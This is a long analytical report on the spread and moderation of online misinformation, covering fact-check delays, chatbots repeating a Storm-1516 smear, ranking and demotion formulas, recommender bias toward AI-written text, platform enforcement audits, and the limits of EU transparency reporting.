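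Repeats of a claim are much easier to check in time. If later copies would get another 1 million views, and claim matching immediately catches the copies that account for 90% of them, the original 14-hour check can appear in time for 900,000 views. A slow check can therefore still be worthwhile if people keep repeating the claim. But the Storm-1516 stories about Zelenskyy faded sharply after a week, so a check that took that long would have missed most of the discussion.

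Low coverage limits Community Notes more than delay does. If notes reach 6.9% of false posts, as in NewsGuard's sample, and appear after 80% of the engagement has happened, about 1.4% of engagement with false posts happens while a note is visible. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different samples and assumes that posts with notes are as popular as those without. Showing every existing note instantly would raise the share to at most 6.9%, while showing a note on every false post with the same delay would raise it to 20%.

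### When the evidence is false

A program that searches for evidence soon after a claim appears may find little except the claim itself. On 20 October 2026, a video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, of misconduct. AI had probably generated the video, which researchers linked to Storm-1516. More than 850,000 people watched it in its first day before X suspended the account, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

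NewsGuard found that Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation the next morning to users who asked about it. AI Overview cited pages that didn't mention the matter. A fact-check by Lead Stories (2026) is dated 21 October, the same day as those answers. It reported that the real person named in the video denied being the man in it.

People who study search engines call this a data void. Many users are asking about something that reliable sources haven't covered yet, so whoever writes about it first supplies most of the results. Storm-1516 may have benefited from the void without trying to influence chatbots. Either way, the chatbots would have done better to abstain and tell users that the only source was an unverified video.

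Propagandists can also fill the gap deliberately. They can plant false documents, push them up the search results, or reword a claim so that a checker searches for the wrong thing, as Wei and colleagues describe. A checker that counts how many sources agree is particularly easy to mislead. Decode39 reports that 11 sites in the Pravda network, a group of nearly 300 websites that pose as news outlets, repeated an invented Human Rights Watch finding about Ukrainians who died fleeing the draft.

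A checker who treats those 11 sites as independent can become far too confident in a claim. Suppose the checker starts with even odds that the claim is true, and each site is twice as likely to publish it if it is true than if it is false. Eleven independent reports would raise the odds to 2^11, or 2,048 to 1. If one operator controls all the sites, their reports count as one, and the odds are only 2 to 1. If the operator would publish the claim whether or not it was true, the odds stay even. Checking who runs the sources can therefore be more useful than finding more of them.

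Web search may still do more good than harm. In the test by NPR and NewsGuard, most chatbots resisted falsehoods that propaganda sites had already published. But the falsehoods had been circulating for up to seven months, often long enough for others to correct them. NPR also cites research by Wack, which found that AI tools give inaccurate answers more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Automated checkers therefore depend on the slower work of reporters and fact-checkers, and are weakest in the hours before that work is published.

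### Warning people in advance

Many election rumours reuse the same plots, so it may be possible to answer them before they appear. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis and the California Institute of Technology tested this with 4,293 registered voters before the 2024 American election, as Savat (2026) describes in *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds*. The approach, called pre-bunking, shows people a weakened version of a false claim with accurate information, so that they recognise the claim when they meet it later.

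The researchers randomly assigned each voter to one of five rumours, such as those about voting machines or hacked elections. Some voters read a short AI-written article warning them about the rumour, while others read about remote work and urban planning. Everyone then read a persuasive article promoting the rumour, which the researchers had adapted from the right-wing site Breitbart. Confidence in the rumour rose by 0.43 points on a 10-point scale among voters who had not read the warning, and fell slightly among those who had. The benefit was smaller a week later but had not disappeared.

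Once experts had refined the AI's instructions, its articles worked no worse than ones that people had also reviewed. That makes the method quick to extend to new versions of an old rumour, and the team has released a tool that drafts such articles from trusted facts.

An increase of 0.43 points is small, so the warning had little to prevent. The experiment also ensured that people read the warning just before the false article. On a social network, most people would scroll past it or never see it, and those most attached to a rumour might be the least willing to read a warning about it. An advance warning can't establish whether officials in Millbrook threw away ballots last night. But it can explain how officials handle ballots and why old photographs of envelopes keep reappearing, which may persuade people to wait for evidence before they share the post.

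## What do ranking algorithms do with fake news?

Fact-checks and Community Notes often arrive after a false post has reached most of its audience, but ranking affects the post from the start. Some researchers blame engagement ranking for spreading falsehoods. Others want platforms to use ranking to slow the spread of suspect posts before anyone has checked them.

### How a feed scores a post

To rank posts by engagement, a program estimates how likely a particular user is to click on each post, reply to it or share it. It multiplies each probability by a weight that the platform has chosen, then adds up the results:

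score = (click weight × click probability) + (reply weight × reply probability) + (share weight × share probability)

In an invented example, the weights are 0.2 for a click, 1 for a reply and 2 for a share, and the probabilities are percentages. A false post has a 20% chance of a click, a 2% chance of a reply and a 3% chance of a share, so it scores 4 + 2 + 6 = 12. A true post has the same chances of a click and a reply but only a 1% chance of a share, so it scores 4 + 2 + 2 = 8. The false post ranks higher because the user is more likely to share it, and the score doesn't take accuracy into account.

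Real formulas have more terms but work similarly. Twitter published its formula in 2023, which no major platform had done before, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes the steps. The program collected about 1,500 posts for each user, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed, and a simple model narrowed these down. A neural network then predicted how the user would react to each remaining post. In the final sum, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5, so a reply counted as much as 27 likes. X still adds up weighted predictions, but the weight of a reply was down to 5 in the figures it published in August 2026.

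### Demoting a post that may be false

Suppose the platform also uses a classifier to estimate the probability *p* that a post is false, and multiplies each post's score by 1 − 0.5*p*. If *p* is 0.6 for the false post, its score falls from 12 to 8.4, which still beats the true post's 8. The true post takes the lead once the false post's *p* passes two thirds. At 0.8, for example, the false post's score falls to 7.2.

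The true post usually won't have a *p* of 0, though. If the classifier gives it 0.2, its score falls from 8 to 7.2, the same as the false post's score when its *p* is 0.8. Demotion therefore depends on how well the classifier separates the two posts. If it gives every post the same high *p*, the ranking doesn't change.

Demotion is attractive because it lets the platform act on a suspicion. A filter that removes posts only when *p* is above 0.95 would leave both posts alone. Demotion would lower the false one, and if the classifier was wrong, the post would lose some of its audience but stay online. However, this formula can at most halve a score, so a false post that scored more than 16 would still outrank the true post, even if the classifier were certain and the true post kept its full score of 8. A harsher formula would stop more of these posts but would also do more damage to true posts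 that the classifier misjudged.

The correct value of *p* also depends on how common false posts are. Many researchers train classifiers on collections in which half the articles are false. A score of 0.8 from such a classifier means odds of 4 to 1 that an article is false only if half of the articles it is used on are false. If 1% of posts on the platform are false, the same evidence gives odds of 4 to 99, or a probability of about 4%. With *p* at 0.04, the false post's score would barely change, from 12 to about 11.8. A platform that wants demotion to have much effect on rare falsehoods must therefore demote many posts that are probably true.

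Even a mild demotion can greatly reduce the views of a post that is spreading quickly. Suppose a post starts with 1,000 views, and each view leads on average to 0.9 more through sharing and recommendations. The post will get 1,000 / (1 − 0.9), or 10,000 views in all. If demotion cuts the 0.9 by a tenth, to 0.81, the total falls to about 5,300. If each view leads to only 0.3 more, a one-tenth cut reduces the total only from about 1,430 to 1,370.

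This feedback also makes reach hard to predict from published code. Twitter boosted paying subscribers' posts, for example, but the Knight First Amendment Institute notes that the resulting increase in reach could be less than double or more than fourfold, depending on the user and the post.

### Do falsehoods spread faster?

The best-known evidence on how false news spreads comes from a 2018 study by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral of true and false stories on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. False stories spread faster, farther and more broadly than true ones. The researchers thought novelty was part of the reason, since false stories tended to be more surprising.

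Vosoughi and colleagues studied only stories that fact-checkers had examined, so even the true ones had struck somebody as doubtful, and ordinary news may spread differently. When Juul and Ugander compared true and false stories that had reached the same number of people in a 2021 study, most of the differences in how they spread disappeared. False stories tended to reach more people, but they didn't spread in a distinctive way that a filter could look for.

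The 2018 study also provides little evidence about ranking. Twitter showed posts mainly in chronological order until 2016, so for most of the study period people shared false stories with little influence from a ranking algorithm. Li and Gao argue more generally that studies based on records of what people shared can't show whether a story spread because people liked it or because the ranking algorithm kept showing it to them.

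Their own data on X make unreliable sources look less successful. They used a collection of 40 million posts about the 2024 American election and classified each post by the websites it linked to. Posts linking to unreliable sites received, on average, about a third as many views as posts linking to reliable ones.

Reliable outlets also have far more followers, which can hide an advantage that unreliable accounts have in other respects. Science Feedback adjusted for this by counting each post's likes, comments and shares per 1,000 followers. The table shows the averages for accounts that repeatedly posted misinformation and for credible ones.

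| Platform | Credible accounts | Unreliable accounts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 0.7 | 8 | 11 |
| X | 1.26 | 11.9 | 9 |
| Facebook | 0.62 | 4.8 | 8 |
| Instagram | 4.3 | 13.3 | 3 |
| TikTok | 12.7 | 27 | 2 |
| LinkedIn | 1.6 | 2.2 | not significant |

Science Feedback's own ratios are slightly higher for three platforms, at about 10 for X, 9 for Facebook and 4 for Instagram. In its first measurement, in spring 2025, the advantage was only about 4 on X but already about 8 on YouTube and 7 on Facebook, according to *What our first measurement says about disinformation on major platforms in Europe*.

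Small accounts often get more engagement per follower than large ones, so account size could explain some of the advantage. When Science Feedback compared accounts with similar numbers of followers, the advantage remained on YouTube, X, Facebook and Instagram. On TikTok it remained only among accounts with more than 360,000 followers.

More engagement per follower doesn't necessarily mean more engagement overall. At the average rate, an unreliable X account with the average following of 115,000 would get about 1,370 interactions per post, while a credible account with the average 1.03 million followers would get about 1,300. On TikTok, the same calculation gives about 3,200 for the unreliable account and 11,300 for the credible one. These figures are rough because the averages combine accounts of very different sizes, but they show how a high engagement rate can make up for a small following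 on one platform but not on another.

Unreliable accounts on X and YouTube got about five times as many views per follower as credible ones, and on TikTok about twice as many. The ranking algorithm may not explain the whole gap, because unreliable accounts may also have more devoted followers or post more exciting material. Engagement ranking would then add to their existing advantage by showing their posts to more people when the first viewers react. Comparing accounts can't separate these causes, which would require changing the algorithm and keeping everything else the same.

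### Likes, replies and a different formula

Li and Gao did this in a simulation. They rebuilt part of Twitter's 2023 algorithm, trained it on the election posts and adjusted the simulated engagement to match what had happened on the platform. They suspected that the problem was that the algorithm adds up different kinds of engagement, so enough likes can make up for a lack of replies. Likes and reposts take one click, whereas a reply or a quote (a repost with a comment) usually takes some thought.

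Posts that linked to unreliable sites depended more on quick reactions than posts that linked to reliable ones. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of combined replies, reposts and quotes when the linked site was unreliable, compared with 46% when it was reliable.

Changing the ranking weights didn't help much. Li and Gao tried 2,083 combinations, and about three quarters increased the relative exposure of unreliable sources. Counting only replies and quotes helped slightly. X's 2026 weights made no significant difference.

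They had more success with a gate that reduces the score of any post that the algorithm expects to draw few replies and quotes:

new score = old score / (1 + e^(−(*s* − *θ*)/*c*))

Here *s* is the part of the old score that comes from replies and quotes, *θ* is the threshold, and *c* determines how sharply the gate closes. Suppose *θ* is 1, *c* is 0.5 and two posts both score 4. If replies and quotes contribute 2 points to the first post's score, its new score is about 3.5. If they contribute only 0.5 points to the second post's score, its new score is about 1.1.

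With a threshold of 2, the share of exposure that went to unreliable sources fell by about 8%. That exposure went to reliable sources instead, and the algorithm's predicted engagement per view rose. The reduction is small, since a 20% share of views would fall only to 18.4%.

The gate is a very inaccurate filter. It cut the scores of 63% of posts from unreliable sources by at least half, but did the same to 47% of posts from reliable ones. It can still shift exposure toward reliable sources, even when many of their posts lose points, because a post's position depends on how its score compares with those of other posts. This is the best argument for holding back falsehoods without detecting them, but the gate's inaccuracy limits its effect.

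The gate also left the same posts in the top tenth of the ranking, where changes would matter most, and mostly reordered posts in the middle. On the real platform, the most-viewed tenth of the posts Li and Gao examined had received 98% of the views. A false post that was about to become popular might therefore keep its place.

The simulation also left out how people would adapt to the change. If replies became essential to ranking, propagandists could end every post with a provocative question, and angry replies would count as much as thoughtful ones. Li and Gao judged websites rather than claims, so their result applies to unreliable sources, which also publish accurate stories.

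A platform can instead include reliability in the ranking. *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (2026) describes a method that rearranges an existing feed to show more credible sources while keeping engagement at a similar level. An ordering is Pareto optimal if no other ordering would improve credibility without reducing engagement, or improve engagement without reducing credibility. Swapping two posts with engagement scores of 8.1 and 8 barely reduces engagement, so the method can put the more credible one first, but swapping posts that score 12 and 8 reduces it much more. The method works without information about how the platform produced the original order, so in principle users could run it themselves.

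### When recommenders prefer AI-written fakes

Some news apps recommend articles mainly by comparing their text with what a user has read before. *LLM-Generated Fake News Induces Truth Decay in News Ecosystem* (Hu, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI-written fake news would affect such a system. The study used celebrity stories that a fact-checking site had rated, and records of which stories 5,000 Twitter users had shared or commented on. It trained two recommenders, LSTUR and NRMS, to predict which story a user would interact with next.

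Each list contained equal numbers of real and fake stories. When all the articles were human-written, real stories had a clear advantage, filling about 57% of the top five places in LSTUR's rankings. The researchers then added an AI-written version of every article. The language model paraphrased the real articles, but it produced the fake versions in three ways: paraphrasing the original, rewriting it to be more convincing, or writing a new article from the title and main content. The table shows the results for LSTUR.

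| AI-written fakes added to the list | Real stories in the top five | Fake stories in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 43.4% |
| GPT-4o mini, paraphrased | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| GPT-4o mini, more convincing | 52.6% | 47.5% |
| GPT-4o mini, new article | 55.2% | 44.9% |
| Llama 3.1, paraphrased | 53.2% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1, more convincing | 49.8% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1, new article | 53.2% | 46.8% |

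Real stories fell in the rankings every time, but fakes ranked above them only when Llama had made the fakes more convincing, and then by less than half a percentage point. The pattern was similar with NRMS. The results got worse when AI-written articles also entered users' reading histories and the recommenders' training data. As the AI-written share of that material grew, fake articles written from a title and main content eventually ranked above real ones.

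Hu and colleagues call this "truth decay", but part of it comes from machine writing rather than falsehood. AI paraphrases of real stories always took more of the top five places than the human-written originals. Fakes that AI had paraphrased or made more convincing also outranked human-written fakes, but fakes it had written as new articles did not. With GPT-4o mini, the paraphrased real stories did best. The comparison also favoured the fakes, because the researchers had AI make some of them more convincing but only paraphrase the real stories. They assumed that honest publishers would use AI only to paraphrase, which may no longer hold now that many newspapers use it.

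The researchers think the recommenders ranked AI text higher because it is more predictable. They measured predictability by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average score described earlier for detecting machine text, so it is low when a language model assigns each next word a high probability. But perplexity doesn't explain all their results. The fakes written from a title had the lowest perplexity, yet when AI text appeared only in the list of candidates, they ranked below the fakes that AI had made more convincing.

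The experiment was a simulation with two fairly old types of recommender and one kind of news. No real user saw the AI-written versions, so the experiment can't show whether people would have clicked on them. A platform that ranks by predicted clicks and shares could give different results from one that mainly compares text.

### Why some search systems favour AI text

Search systems have shown a similar bias. Many compare embeddings, as claim matching does, to find the passages most similar to a question. Earlier studies found that these systems often ranked an AI-written passage above a human-written one with the same meaning, a tendency researchers call source bias.

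Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, repeated the test and got the same result for four systems trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of search questions with passages that people had marked as relevant. The systems they tested without that training did not consistently show this preference. One of them, E5, strongly preferred AI-written passages in a collection about scientific claims but human-written ones in a collection of general questions.

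The clearest evidence came from a system called Contriever, which ranked human-written passages first more often before it was trained on MS MARCO and AI-written ones first more often afterwards. Before the training, it put a relevant human-written passage first in about 28% of searches about scientific claims and a relevant AI-written one first in 23%. After the training, the figures for the same passages were 24% and 31%.

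A larger study, *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026), supports this explanation. It tested 13 systems on 14 collections. The five systems trained mainly on relevance labels favoured AI text in every collection, though not always by a statistically significant amount. The other eight gave mixed results. When the researchers trained three of those eight on MS MARCO, all three shifted towards AI text.

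They trace the shift to the passages that people had marked as relevant. These tended to be more predictable and to use slightly more specific words than other passages, as AI-written text does. A system can therefore learn to treat these features as signs of relevance. Predictability alone explains little, though, because more predictable passages scored only slightly higher (the correlation between perplexity and the systems' scores was about −0.03 to −0.02). Xion and Nejdl also found that perplexity was a poor guide to what their systems preferred.

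Since the bias comes from training, engineers can reduce it. Huang and colleagues did so by balancing the training examples and by removing the part of the embedding that reflected these surface features. Older search systems that match keywords show no consistent preference, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025).

These tests compared passages with the same meaning, so they don't show that search systems prefer falsehoods. The bias toward AI-written text would favor false articles over true ones only if AI wrote a larger share of the false ones. For example, if AI wrote 80% of false articles and 40% of true ones, and AI-written articles got 10% more views than human-written ones, the bias would raise average views by 8% for false articles and 4% for true ones.

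### Experiments on real feeds

Field experiments can show what happens when real people get a different feed, but most have measured political attitudes, not exposure to misinformation. The main exceptions come from experiments that academics ran with Meta around the 2020 American election. In one, Guess and colleagues switched some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. These users saw more content from untrustworthy sources than people who kept the ranked feed. In another, they removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds, which reduced exposure to untrustworthy sources but also left people knowing less about the news.

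The chronological experiment suggests that switching off ranking can make things worse, perhaps because it also switches off demotion. But Bagchi and colleagues later pointed out that Meta had introduced temporary measures against misinformation around the election, so the ranked feed used for comparison may have looked better than usual. Neither change had a detectable effect on polarisation.

Researchers have since found a way to rearrange feeds without a platform's help. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension that intercepted posts before they reached a user's X feed. The posts arrived in batches of 35, including five advertisements. The extension sent the text to a server, where a classifier identified the political posts and another program rescored them. The extension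 then displayed the batch in its new order.

After ten days of seeing less hostile political content, participants felt about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party, relative to their own, on a 100-degree scale. This is good evidence that ranking can affect how people feel about their opponents. It isn't evidence about fake news, because a post can be hostile without being false, and vice versa.

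Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) extended the method to Facebook, X and Reddit in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives for up to six months around the 2024 American election. Two alternatives promoted posts with qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one of these also demoted insults and outrage. A third promoted posts that challenged political stereotypes, a fourth chose political posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats, and the fifth added posts from 95 credible news sources.

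Together, the five alternatives reduced the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by about 1.5 degrees, a small change but equal to about two and a half years of the average increase over recent decades. Participants spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but about 20 seconds a day more on X, so a less divisive feed doesn't necessarily reduce the time people spend on a platform. Participants also reported somewhat worse experiences on the platforms.

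The alternatives had no detectable effect on news knowledge overall, even though one of them added credible news. The main results don't include how many false posts people saw. Adding reliable news lowers the share of false posts without removing any. If 2 of 100 posts in a feed are false, adding 10 reliable ones lowers the false share from 2% to 1.8%, but the user can still see both false ones.

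Stray and colleagues chose to add good content partly because most people rarely encounter misleading posts, so removing those posts might have little effect on the average user. But as with the surveys of social media use, an average could hide a benefit to the few people who see such posts most often.

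## Do platforms use the filters they have?

A false post may stay up because the filter missed it, or because the platform knew about it and took no action. Researchers can study the second possibility by finding false posts, reporting them and recording what the platform does.

### Climate videos on YouTube and TikTok

Science Feedback worked with Maldita.es, a Spanish fact-checking organisation, on *YouTube and TikTok rarely act on climate misinformation*, published in October 2026. They searched for terms common in misleading climate posts, and an AI model picked out 331 TikTok videos and 894 YouTube videos, in French and Spanish, that probably broke the platforms' rules. Fact-checkers reviewed the most-viewed ones and confirmed violations in 87 on TikTok and 82 on YouTube. The team reported these, then reported another 87 on TikTok and 81 on YouTube from known repeat offenders, for a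 total of 337.

YouTube has no rule against climate misinformation as such, but it bans adverts on it, so the team reported only videos that were earning money. YouTube answered none of the reports, and three days later fewer than 5% of the videos showed signs of having lost their adverts. Creators get 55% of the net advertising revenue and YouTube keeps the rest, so the company was profiting from videos that its own rule bars from carrying adverts. In an earlier test, described in *YouTube Lies* (2026), Maldita.es reported videos from 20 channels with over 21 million subscribers between them, and all the videos kept earning.

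TikTok prohibits climate misinformation, but it restricted only a small minority of the videos, mostly by demoting them under a different rule, on conspiracy theories. The team appealed 147 times, and TikTok didn't change any of its decisions.

TikTok left up conspiracy videos that made almost the same claims as videos it had demoted. It may have disagreed with the fact-checkers about what its rule covers, but that can't explain why it treated similar videos differently. Hurried or inconsistent moderation could explain the difference. TikTok now has fewer people to do this work, with 3,738 human moderators for the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024, according to *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026).

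These tests can't measure how well a filter detects false posts, because the testers could only report videos that were still online. Suppose a filter removes 900 of 1,000 false videos, and testers report the other 100. If the platform acts on five, the testers record a response rate of 5%, although the filter had removed 90% of the false videos. The tests do show that these videos weren't hard to find, since two small organisations found them with a list of search terms and an AI model.

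### Ireland's presidential election

Microsoft, Meta, Google and TikTok agreed to review urgent reports from observers quickly during Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, under a voluntary arrangement called the Rapid Response System. The Irish branch of the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a partly EU-funded network that studies disinformation, flagged 177 items. O’Brien and Culloty (2026), who work for the branch, describe what happened to these items in *Are Tech Companies Meeting Obligations to Protect Elections?* The table covers the three largest groups of items.

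| Platform | Electoral disinformation: acted on / flagged | AI-generated election content: acted on / flagged | Illegal content: acted on / flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 12 / 30 | 5 / 10 | 7 / 7 |
| Facebook | 0 / 26 | 0 / 2 | 21 / 21 |
| YouTube | 0 / 13 | 8 / 9 | 1 / 1 |
| Instagram | 1 / 11 | 0 / 3 | 20 / 20 |
| LinkedIn | 0 / 5 | 0 / 2 | none flagged |
| Total | 13 / 85 | 13 / 26 | 49 / 49 |

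The illegal items were mostly photographs of spoiled ballots, which nobody in Ireland may share before the polls close. The platforms quickly removed or blocked all 49 of these items, so they could act in time when they wanted to. The platforms other than TikTok acted on only 1 of 55 items of electoral disinformation.

The platforms replied that the posts complied with their rules, usually without explaining why. They didn't generally cite a lack of evidence, although a claim about the nomination process takes some checking, whereas a moderator can recognise a photograph of a ballot at a glance. YouTube said that all 13 of its items complied, including claims that the election was rigged. Nine of the 13 came from accounts that were earning money on YouTube.

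The platforms may have interpreted their own rules correctly. EDMO flagged only items that it believed broke the rules, but O'Brien and Culloty note that the examples in the rules are almost all about where people vote, who may vote and attempts to stop people from voting. If a company writes a narrow rule, that is still its choice, though it made the choice before anyone reported a post.

Some decisions are harder to defend. EDMO reported five TikTok posts claiming that the Irish government had banned candidates from running, and supplied evidence that this was untrue, but TikTok removed only one. On Facebook, a fabricated quotation made it appear that a High Court judge had questioned whether the nomination process was constitutional. EDMO sent Meta six versions of the story along with a fact-check by TheJournal, Meta's fact-checking partner in Ireland. Meta replied that the posts didn't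 break its rules. A partner's verdict of "False" should lead to a label and a demotion even when the rules don't call for removal, yet O'Brien and Culloty saw no sign that Meta had applied the fact-check. They couldn't have seen a demotion from outside, but a label would have been visible.

The election also exposed weaknesses in detection. EDMO warned the platforms about ballot photographs before polling day, but O'Brien and Culloty found no evidence that any of them looked for them in advance. Most platforms removed smears against one candidate only after his campaign team reported them and he complained publicly, according to the Irish Examiner's *Social media's 'spoil the vote' campaign helped spread disinformation, report says*.

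### A second opinion on posts left up

Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between platforms and users in the EU, judges whether platforms followed their own rules. Unlike fact-checkers who report posts, it has no stake in the result. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), in the year to March 2026 it reviewed 310 posts that platforms had left up after someone reported them as misinformation, and it sided with the platform on 214 of them (69%). For posts reported as hate speech, it sided with the platform only 30% of the time.

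So platforms leave up many reported falsehoods because their rules allow them. The other 96 posts, or 31%, did break the rules. The 31% covers only disputes that somebody took further, so it isn't the failure rate for all reports.

A ruling doesn't guarantee action either, because the centre's decisions aren't binding. In one TikTok video about the war in Ukraine, someone had used AI to replace a newsreader's words and match his lips to the new ones. The centre decided that the video broke TikTok's rules and told the company, but the video was still online in mid-April 2026.

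### Meta's change of policy

In January 2025 Meta began using some of its filters less. It ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and required its automatic systems to be more confident before acting on a post. It also stopped scanning most new posts for violations and relied more on users' reports, according to Platformer's *How Meta’s take on Community Notes misses the mark*. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg explained that there had been "too many mistakes and too much censorship" (Hammer, 2025, *Meta ends fact-checking program on Facebook and Instagram*). Platformer accepts that high error rates frustrated him but says he was also motivated by fear of retribution from Donald Trump, who was about to return to the presidency.

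Meta has since published figures on its mistakes. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), precision was above 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was wrong. By mid-2026, it was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The figures begin after the policy change, so they can't show how much it helped.

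A higher threshold should make removals more accurate, but it also lets more rule-breaking posts through. Meta reports that the prevalence of such posts has stayed steady in most areas, although violent and graphic content became more common in the first half of 2026, which the company attributes to real-world events. These figures are a poor measure of misinformation, because most posts that fact-checkers rate false don't break Meta's rules and so wouldn't be counted.

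Meta still works with fact-checkers in the EU, and it filters adverts much more strictly than posts. According to Meta's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* report for the second half of 2025, it holds every advert back for 24 hours while software and people review it. So Meta does check content before anyone sees it when it thinks the expense is justified. Reviewing every post this way would be far more expensive, and users would hardly accept a day's delay.

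### The free-expression objection

Most false statements are legal, and many people think platforms should leave them alone. In the first half of 2025, platforms made 99% of their moderation decisions in the EU to enforce their own terms rather than to remove content reported as illegal, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Private companies are therefore deciding which lawful statements people can easily find.

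Platforms also make many mistakes. Meta estimates that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content people produced in the third quarter of 2025. But people produced hundreds of billions of pieces, and 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) also describes a bug that briefly more than doubled the number of false positives. Across all platforms, users in the EU appealed against 165 million decisions in two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. People mostly appeal when they think they have a good case, so 30% isn't the error rate for all decisions. But users who don't appeal may never get a wrong decision corrected.

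A more accurate filter wouldn't answer the objection, because the platform can be wrong about the facts. In February 2021 Facebook began to remove claims that people had made the virus that causes COVID-19. It stopped in May, when scientists still disputed the origin of the virus. Under the original rule, a perfect classifier would have suppressed one side of that dispute. People who thought the claim was false also had reason to object, since they could no longer see the best arguments for it or answer them in public.

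Handing the decision to fact-checkers doesn't settle who should judge, because they make mistakes too. In the study by Renault and colleagues, they agreed with each other only 59.3% of the time. They also choose which claims to check, so one political side may get more of the labels even if every verdict is correct. A newspaper that misjudges a story misleads its own readers, and its rivals can correct it, but a platform that misjudges a claim can hide it from billions of people, along with any rebuttal that a filter mistakes for the claim.

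The objection is stronger if Platformer is right that Meta relaxed its filters out of fear of a president, because fear of the next president might lead the company to tighten them.

### Replies to the objection

Defenders of fact-checking reply that it removed very little speech. PolitiFact, one of Meta's American partners, explains that when fact-checkers rated a post false, Meta demoted it and notified people who had shared it or tried to. The post stayed up, and a label gives readers more information.

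This reply is stronger for labels than for demotion. Even a mild demotion can halve the audience of a fast-spreading post, and the person who wrote it may not notice. Demotion has also been harder to challenge. Appeals Centre Europe only began accepting disputes about it in March 2026.

The error figures also cover every kind of rule, and misinformation rules may account for few of the mistakes. When Appeals Centre Europe reviewed posts that platforms had removed, it disagreed with the platform in 48% of cases about nudity and 65% of those about restricted goods, such as drugs. It agreed with all 12 removals for misinformation. Twelve cases are too few to establish an error rate, but they don't support the idea that misinformation rules are the main source of wrongful removals.

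Some claims can be checked without an agreed judge of truth. Reasonable people disagreed about where the virus came from, but the Irish courts service could confirm that the judge had never said the words quoted on Facebook. A platform could reserve its strongest measures for claims that can be checked this way, and only label the rest or leave them alone. It would then avoid the harder judgements, but it would let through many misleading posts that contain no clear falsehood.

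A platform can't avoid influencing what people see. Its ranking algorithm already promotes some lawful posts over others, so a widely seen false post may owe part of its audience to the platform. Declining to demote the post leaves that promotion in place. Anyone who objects to all such influence would also have to object to engagement ranking.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

As O'Brien and Culloty explain, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is aimed at systemic risks. It doesn't make false statements illegal or require platforms to remove them. The largest platforms, those with at least 45 million users a month in the EU, must assess how their services could harm elections and public debate, then take steps to reduce the danger. A platform may have broken the law if its systems keep spreading false posts or paying the people who write them, but ignoring a single false post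 isn't necessarily a violation.

The act is more specific about procedure. Platforms must explain each restriction to the user and send a record of it to a public database. Users can appeal to the platform, then to a body such as Appeals Centre Europe. The largest platforms must also publish reports twice a year, and these have followed a common template since early 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

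The reports and the database should agree, but often don't. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared them for the second half of 2025. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions against users' content on its own initiative and under its own rules, but the database had only about 170,000. X reported 21 million such actions, and the database had none. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automatic moderation but didn't mark any database entry as fully automated.

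### What the error figures leave out

Platforms must also report how accurate their automatic systems are. The table shows some of the figures Trujillo and colleagues collected, which cover violations of all kinds.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of tested posts that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | about 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
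| YouTube, excluding adverts | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| X | 98.84% | 99.80% | 98.65% | 75% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

The last column is a calculation from the other three. A system's errors consist of the rule-breaking posts it misses and the acceptable posts it flags. If all three figures describe the same set of posts, the share that broke the rules must be

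share = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − 2 × recall + recall / precision)

For TikTok this is 0.082 / 0.085, or 96%. Rule-breaking posts can't be nearly that common on TikTok, so the company seems to have tested its system on a very unusual collection, perhaps mostly posts it had already flagged. Such a test would leave out posts nobody had noticed, so a recall of 94% would show little about how many rule-breaking posts the system misses on the platform.

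Snapchat's figures imply a share above 100%, so they can't all describe the same posts. They may be averages from different systems or countries. Facebook's accuracy is evidently rounded, but its figures fit a realistic mix of posts. Its recall of 52% looks poor beside TikTok's but may be the more credible estimate. If it is right, Facebook's automatic systems miss almost half of the content they are meant to detect, so unwillingness to use them can't be the whole problem.

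Taken literally, YouTube's reported recall for posts means that its system missed 9,985 of every 10,000 that broke the rules. The system was still right 98.9% of the time because almost all the posts were acceptable. The recall is so low that YouTube may have defined the term in an unusual way. For adverts, it reported a recall of 99.96%.

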